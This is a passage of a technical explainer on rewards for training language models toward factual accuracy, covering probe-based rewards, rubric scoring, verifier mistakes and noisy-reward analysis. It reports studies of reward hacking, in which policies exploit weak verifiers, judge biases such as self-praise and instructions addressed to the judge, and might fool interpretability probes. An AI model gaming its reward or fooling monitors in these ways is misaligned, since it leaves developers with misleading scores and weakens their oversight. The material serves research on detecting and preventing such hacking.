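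If the classification probe puts the probability of an error at 0.7 or higher, the policy has to respond to the flagged span. For example, if it wrote that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910, it can keep the date, retract it by saying it is unsure of the year, or correct it to 1911. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeded. They were trained on about 660,000 repairs that the original Gemma made and Gemini graded. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

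The estimates from these two probes become the reward. The policy writes a group of 32 repairs for each flagged span. A correction can earn up to 0.95, but a retraction only about 0.62, because retracting is easier and the policy would otherwise do it instead of correcting. Keeping the span earns nothing. A copy of the original Gemma also checks each repair; vague repairs earn 0 and illegible ones earn −0.2.

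### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. The table shows the drop in unsupported spans per answer, averaged over three runs.

| System | Unsupported spans per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Plus repairs placed in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
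| Minus errors repaired, plus true spans spoiled | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10% comes from the policy itself. Another 35% comes from inserting each repair into the answer while the policy is still writing. With the correction in its context, the policy makes fewer errors afterwards because it no longer builds on the mistake, and perhaps also because the correction makes it more careful. The last 13% comes directly from repairing the errors.

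Most of the gain therefore requires the monitoring system to run whenever the model answers a question, but much of it does not require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring system and inserted repairs, already reduced errors by about 31%. Training Gemma to imitate the graded repairs raised this reduction to 39% in a single run but did not reduce errors in its unassisted answers.

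The 58% figure also includes the effect of best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged span, the policy writes 32 repairs. The system selects the most common action among them, then uses the repair with the highest probe score for that action. With one repair per span, the reduction works out to 57%, so the extra sampling adds little once the policy is trained.

Sampling helps the original Gemma more, and it directly tests whether the probes detect information that the model cannot state. A single repair succeeded for 17% of correctly flagged errors. Choosing from 256 repairs raised this to 22% when Gemma rated them from 1 to 10 in text, and to 34% when the probes rated them. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own text ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

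The monitoring system flagged only 56% of the false spans in answers with inserted repairs, and the policy properly fixed or retracted 58% of the flagged spans, or about a third of all the false spans. About 3% of answers also went off course. In one, the model correctly described a legal case, later wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept retracting whatever it wrote about it.

RLFR's probe rewards cost far less than grading with Gemini, but the published comparison omits the cost of labeling data for the probes. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Paying for Gemini's web searches to grade the same repairs would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. To label the probes' data, Gemini also had to check 5 million spans twice in batches of ten and grade 660,000 repairs, which would cost about $58,000 at the same price per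 request. Including that cost reduces the saving on a first run to about sixfold, though the saving grows each time a developer reuses the probes.

### Confident errors that look like knowledge

Rewards of this kind assume that the model's internal states differ between true and false statements. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) found that this holds for some errors much more than for others. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. It may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. The assumption holds less well for the second error because the model is drawing on a real association, much as it does when it recalls a true fact.

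To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated. They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

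| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's last activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The model's own confidence did not help detect associated errors. A probe did somewhat better, presumably because it was trained on correct labels, but it missed much of the difference between these errors and correct answers. Training the model to decline questions had the same limit, as it learned to decline 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

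Associated errors are most common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, where they accounted for nearly a third of the errors. For example, Curie is so closely linked with Paris that a model could say she was born there with little internal sign of doubt. If the reward scores that claim as highly as "born in Warsaw", training won't correct the error.

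Rewarding confidence directly can reinforce errors. In *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains language models to judge answers, a reward for confident wording at individual tokens pushed the model towards tokens that were confident but wrong. KLCF and RLFR are partly protected because both learn from external labels, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could still reinforce the starting model's mistakes.

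Cheang and colleagues studied only short completions by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to RLFR's larger probes and longer texts. But Prasad and colleagues' AUC of 0.94 covers all errors together, and the AUC for confident errors alone could be much lower.

### Errors from the grader and pressure from the policy

A probe also reproduces its grader's mistakes. If Gemini consistently labels a popular myth as true, the probe learns to do the same, and the final test cannot reveal the problem because Gemini also graded the results. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, which makes widespread labelling errors less likely. However, their test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*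 (2025) found that probes of this kind performed close to chance on data unlike their training data.

The policy may also learn to satisfy the probe. A forum post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, criticises Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, on the grounds that training against a method for reading a model's internals eventually makes that method unreliable. The model may keep the unwanted behaviour and change only the activations that reveal it.

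The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so that the policy cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations. The policy could still find wording that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy, so the researchers also used a KL penalty and the checks for legible, specific repairs.

Their measurements suggest that this worked over 360 training steps. Gemini judged 17% of single repairs successful before training and 52% afterwards, so the policy was not merely raising its probe scores. The probes also remained usable on the trained policy. Using them to select the best of 32 repairs gave a 55% success rate with either the policy's activations or the frozen copy's. Without inserted repairs, the policy made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 51% of the time.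 In robotics, however, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that a reward based on internal features was easy to raise but did not make a robot succeed more often.

The reward did make the policy worse in one way. Before training, the policy kept about 37% of the true spans that the classification probe had wrongly flagged, and after training it kept almost none. Nothing in the reward favoured keeping a true statement, because keeping a span earned no reward and the two repair probes were trained only on repairs to false spans. With inserted repairs, the classification probe wrongly flags about one true span per answer. If that span is Curie's birth year, the trained policy will almost certainly retract it or replace it with a wrong year.

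## Rubrics, checklists and proxy questions

KLCF's checklist holds only facts that the model stated in its own drafts. The weighted criteria of a rubric can also ask for facts missing from those drafts, and can cover how the answer should read and what it should avoid. A developer might write this rubric for the short account of Curie's life, for a verifier to check item by item:

| Item | Criterion | Weight |
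|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives her birthplace, Warsaw, and her birth year, 1867 | 3 |
| 2 | Names both Nobel Prizes, physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911 | 5 |
| 3 | Says that she and her husband discovered polonium and radium | 4 |
| 4 | Has no more than 300 words | 2 |
| 5 | Contains a false statement | −6 |

Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

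R = [ Σ wₖ · gₖ over positive items + Σ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) over negative items ] / Σ |wₖ|

An answer's score is the total weight of the positive items it meets and the negative items it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights, which is 20 here, ignoring signs. An account that meets the first four items but gets her husband's name wrong scores (3 + 5 + 4 + 2)/20, or 0.70. One that leaves out polonium and radium but makes no mistakes scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 6)/20, or 0.80. If the false statement counted for only 1 point, the first account would score higher, 0.93 to 0.73. "I don't know" scores 0.40, because it is short and says nothing false.

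HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, instead subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. The three answers would then score 0.57, 0.71 and 0.14. GRPO gives them the same advantages either way, since for any one prompt the second score is a rescaled version of the first.

The first three items contain the facts to look for, so a verifier can check the account against them much as a grader checks a short answer against a key. The fifth item contains no facts, so the verifier has to check every claim in the account, which is the problem claim-level fact-checkers try to solve.

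### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write good rubrics, but not quickly enough for a large training set. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, based on the question and a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, a figure taken from the reference answer.

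Each criterion also gets a label that determines its weight. In the main experiments, Essential criteria weigh 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls 0.9. A Pitfall describes a mistake to avoid, and an answer earns credit for avoiding it, just as it does for meeting any other criterion.

The researchers compared two ways of calculating the final score. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes the weighted share of criteria met. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation worked better overall. Explicit aggregation makes it easier to see why an answer lost points, but someone has to choose the weights.

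Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With implicit aggregation, the policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. It scored only slightly higher than a policy trained on ratings from a judge that had the reference answer.

A second experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

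| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model with a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. For a task without a reference, using a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points, from 23.9% to 32.0%. But HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so a policy trained on rubrics has been trained on the kind of scoring the test uses. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem because GPQA is scored against an answer key.

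Surprisingly, removing the paper's Pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The researchers suspect that language models write weak Pitfalls because it is hard to anticipate which mistakes a policy will make.

### Criteria from the web, fixed questions and paired answers

A method called QuRL builds its rubrics from web pages. For the Curie prompt, it could turn pages about her into items like the first three above. This allows rubrics for questions that no expert has answered, but errors in the pages can end up in the criteria.

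Another method, ProxyReward, turns an open task into questions with fixed answers. If the task were to write about Curie, one question might be "In which year did she win the chemistry prize?", with 1911 as the correct answer. A model would try to answer the questions using only the policy's text, and the text would score well if it supplied the right answers. The policy could choose any wording and order, and the grader would only have to compare short answers with a key. But such questions mainly test coverage, so a text could answer them all and still contain false statements that no question checks.

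A fixed rubric gives the same score to two answers that meet the same criteria. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a judge write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how the two differ. The judge follows a general guide to good criteria and gives each criterion k a verdict vₖ from −2 (the first answer is worse) to 2 (it is better). The first answer's score is the weighted average of these verdicts, Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons, so during training the system picks one answer at random and compares the other seven with it. Separate programs check fixed requirements such as word limits.

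### What a weak verifier teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. A panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. In a test before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields.

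Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

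By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the apparent new progress in medicine was not recognised by any panel judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the number of mistakes stays constant, because it counts only new credits, and mistakes make up a larger share of these as a policy runs out of real improvements. The panel's scores are therefore better evidence of harm. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

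The remaining 15% to 28% under the strong verifier is harder to interpret, because some of the disputed credits may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The strong verifier scored 80, about the same as the panel members, and the weak one scored 75 to 76. The panel matched the experts no better when only a unanimous rejection counted as a fail.

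### Three kinds of verifier mistake

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had a language model explain why the verifier had failed. The cases split about evenly among three kinds of mistake. The examples of these mistakes use the Curie rubric.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Item 2 passes although the account names only the physics prize |
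| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Item 3 passes because the account says the couple studied radioactive ores |
| Accepting a related topic or idea | 29.4% | Item 1 passes because the account describes a childhood in Poland |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A developer can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria. For example, item 2 asks for two prizes, each with a field and a year, and could be split into two or even four items.

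Running a panel of three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, a measure based on this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when to stop training under the weak verifier.

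The same test showed that the model could already meet most of the criteria. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the medical rubric in its prompt, while the policy trained with the weak verifier scored 0.38 without seeing the rubric. Much of the policy's shortfall came from not being told which content would earn points.

### A judge's taste as part of the reward

A verifier may also respond to features that no criterion mentions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as a sum:

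score = true quality + bias + noise

The researchers define reward hacking as training that increases the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. Ordinary training runs don't reveal either term, so they created a bias of known size. One judge scored answers against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a tone of blessing, the writer's praise of its own answer, and a fixed layout.

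Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the preferred words at about step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matches how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps. The odds ratio for finding the feature in successful versus unsuccessful answers was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. Rewarding successful answers also reinforces the features they tend to contain, whereas the lower scores of unsuccessful answers hinder the learning of features more common in those answers.

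Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. The first judge is surely biased too, so even the run without the bonus does not show what training with a perfectly fair judge would achieve.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Even a verifier that never made a mistake would reward only what the rubric mentions. To see how this affects quality, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric. They chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the starting model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

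The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers think the content of the rubrics explains this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%, and criteria about whether statements are correct carried 3.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that an answer about Curie should contain, but not every false thing it might say about her. During training, the share of presence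 criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The factual correctness rating could fall without individual statements becoming less reliable, because judges were told to base it on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer almost three times as long would therefore get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims were false. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The longer answers are worse for a reader who wants a short, safe answer, but may not be for one who wants as many facts as possible.

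The decline also varied with the verifier and the prompts. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. On HealthBench prompts, the policy trained with the strong verifier lost only 0.24 points. The study did not include a policy retrained with more weight on errors, so the link between the weights and the decline remains a correlation.

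### Leaving out criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a policy that finds an easy way to meet one criterion is rewarded for it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a newly drawn random part of each rubric at every step before computing the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

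Randomly removing criteria does not change which answers training favours on average, but it adds more noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion than to one spread across several. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of one criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so training reinforces the second more steadily.

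The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then tested them on other questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows that judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters).

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
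| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than any late checkpoint, so dropout is most useful to a developer who has no trustworthy judge to show where the peak is. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than using them all. A rival method that puts more weight on criteria where the answers differ did worse still, with a late score of 27.0.

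Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both require a mention of the discovery of radium, removing each one independently with 50% probability eliminates the requirement only a quarter of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria together, which eliminates the requirement half the time. It further improved scores from the stronger judge in both fields and at all three model sizes.

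### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps before training. *ImpossibleRubrics*, by Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), tests rubrics on questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. In one task, the answer must give an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if missing evidence showed that the drug had no effect. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

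For each rubric, an attacking model wrote the highest-scoring answer it could. The attack succeeded if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and a separate checker found that it made claims the evidence did not allow. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks, they succeeded 36% to 98% of the time. With an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, attacks still succeeded 22% to 49% of the time for the three models tested. No attack succeeded on these 45 tasks when the rubrics were built from a list of permitted and forbidden claims.

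The success rates depend heavily on the checker. For the same 45 attacks with the same scores, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The attacker could also read the rubric, while a policy in training usually receives only the rubric's scores but gets many thousands of attempts.

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses such attacks to repair the rubric. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the flaw is serious. A third then revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the repair adds a check for the continent.

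The researchers measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Repair raised the average across nine test sets from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Rubrics barely grew in length, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing actual answers.

Training on the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 to 30.2 with unrepaired rubrics and to 33.6 with repaired ones. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 40.0 to 41.7 with unrepaired rubrics and to 42.4 with repaired ones. None of these training tests measured factual accuracy on its own, so it is unclear whether repair would prevent the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

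### Predicting the first loophole

A list of a judge's weaknesses does not show which one a policy will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict this from what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time receives about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time receives about 1.2. The first should become dominant sooner, even though the second fools the judge more often when it appears.

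The researchers tested fourteen patterns of worthless answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the judge. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No exploited pattern had an exposure below 1.92. In six further runs, the predictions made before training were all correct.

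All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the judge accepted only about a fifth of answers on these problems, so a fake answer that was accepted stood out from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy problems.

The experiments were partly artificial because the researchers planted such answers in the starting model's earlier training data, as the model had written only 19 in about 175,000 responses. The judges also compared mathematics answers with a key and used no rubrics.

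With rubrics, a policy may encounter verifier mistakes much more often, because the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues describe involve ordinary text. Suppose 30% of a policy's accounts of Marie Curie name only one of her two Nobel Prizes, and the verifier gives a fifth of these full credit. It would then wrongly give full credit to about 15 of 256 accounts, even without planted examples. A developer could estimate both rates before training by sampling answers from the policy and having a stronger judge recheck the verifier's decisions.

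## How errors in the reward change what a model learns

The measure that Lyu, Zhao and Qin call exposure predicts which verifier mistake a policy will exploit first. But many mistakes follow no pattern that a policy could exploit, and a short calculation shows how these affect training.

### The factor J

Suppose a verifier gives 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest. It passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If r* is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

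expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) · r*

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier. A verifier that tosses a coin has a = b = 0.5, so J is zero and right and wrong answers earn the same on average. If a and b add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more.

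Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a policy trained with GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards it receives. In the simplest version of their model, each training step changes p in proportion to

−(J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

During training, the policy's errors become rarer if J is positive, stay at the same rate if it is zero and become more common if it is negative. Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because the policy then rarely produces both kinds of answer to compare. The researchers conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors in the reward slow training but don't change its final result. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

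In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python problems while the test results were flipped at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. Each result after 1,410 steps is an average of five runs.

| False positives (a) | False negatives (b) | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
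| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when they stopped, so the experiment does not show that noisy and clean training reach the same final result, as Rad and colleagues say.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the researchers warn that false positives are the more dangerous error. Their formula suggests that which error is worse depends on how hard the prompt is. On a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so learning should be 2.3 times as fast in the first case. Right answers are rare on such a prompt, and without false positives, every answer that passes is right. On a prompt that the policy solves 87.2% of the time, the two values swap, and false negatives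 do more harm.

A KL penalty also changes the conclusion about where training ends. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy's odds of a right answer are the starting odds multiplied by exp(J/β). If a policy starts out right 20% of the time and β is 0.1, a perfect verifier would bring it to almost 100%, and one with a J of 0.36 would bring it to 90%. More training would not close that gap. With β at 0.003, the difference is negligible. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget in which random flips reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. The experiment, unusually, did not limit the size of each update, which may explain part of the loss.

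### From one answer to thirty claims

Suppose a checker grades an account claim by claim, rejecting 3% of true claims and accepting 10% of false ones, independently each time. If the account has only one claim, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.03, or 0.87. For longer accounts, the result depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. An all-or-nothing rule passes an account only if the checker accepts every claim, while averaging scores it by the share of claims accepted.

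| Account | Chance of passing, all-or-nothing | Expected score, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 30 claims, none wrong | 40% | 0.970 |
| 30 claims, one wrong | 4% | 0.941 |
| 30 claims, five wrong | Almost 0% | 0.825 |
| 10 claims, none wrong | 74% | 0.970 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the 30-claim account without errors passes only if the checker wrongly rejects none of its claims, which has probability 0.97³⁰, or 40%. The account with one error passes 4% of the time, so J for telling the two apart is 0.40 − 0.04, or 0.36. The signal is less than half as strong as before, even though the checker is just as accurate.

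Averaging separates the same two accounts by only 0.029. GRPO would enlarge that gap by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but it would also enlarge the checker's random errors, which give each account's score a standard deviation of about 0.03. In a direct comparison of averaged scores, the accurate account scores higher 62% of the time and the flawed one 14%, with ties in the rest. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the figures are 38% and 2%, with ties in the remaining 59%. Averaging therefore produces fewer ties but more wrong rankings. The two rules are about equally informative for finding a single error, because under both the expected gap is roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation of the difference in scores. Either rule needs many comparisons before the checker's mistakes cancel.

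The rules differ more when the policy makes many errors. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, only 2.4% of 30-claim accounts pass the all-or-nothing check. In 82% of groups of eight, every account fails, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Averaging still gives an account with one error a higher reward than an account with five.

The all-or-nothing rule also favours short accounts, even when every claim is true. In the table, an accurate account with ten claims passes 74% of the time and one with thirty claims passes 40% of the time, a difference nearly as large as the penalty for a factual error. Random errors in judging individual claims therefore create a systematic bias toward short answers. Averaging does not have this bias, and Binary RAR's leniency toward unsupported claims should weaken it.

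Real checkers also violate the assumption of independence. If a search finds nothing about an obscure chemist, the checker may reject every true claim in every account of the chemist's life. The whole group then scores badly, and the reward mainly favors accounts that say less. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain some of it.

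Mistakes also tend to repeat. A checker that accepts 10% of false claims may accept the same 10% every time. If one of these is a popular myth about Curie, the checker always accepts that myth, and further training will not average the mistake away.

Error rates also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer who measured J only before training could therefore be using a much worse verifier by the end.

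### How much random error a policy tolerates

The best-known evidence that models can learn despite reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of them, giving every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Training failed when half of the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero.

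Another experiment in the same paper makes this result less impressive. The researchers ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space. Checking the answers therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points. Most of the improvement came from getting the model to use abilities it already had, which almost any reward that encouraged reasoning could do. The same may not hold for factual writing, because using these phrases cannot help a model recall facts it never learned.

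The result also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models given random rewards improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain is that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%.

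The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected reversals on individual answers to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation in which individual reversals did more harm. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A possible reason is that reversing a group of eight right answers gives them all 0, which has no effect. If each answer has its own 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight scores differently from the others, and the update then favours some right answers over others for no reason. Claim-level checkers produce errors on individual answers, since they make different mistakes on each one.

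### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Errors do much more damage when they depend on something the policy can write. Egashira and colleagues showed this with sums whose true answer they could always compute, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built different errors into the verifier and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy for two of the cases in the next table, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

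| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random flips | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning while the policy changed its format |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau below the accuracy of clean training |
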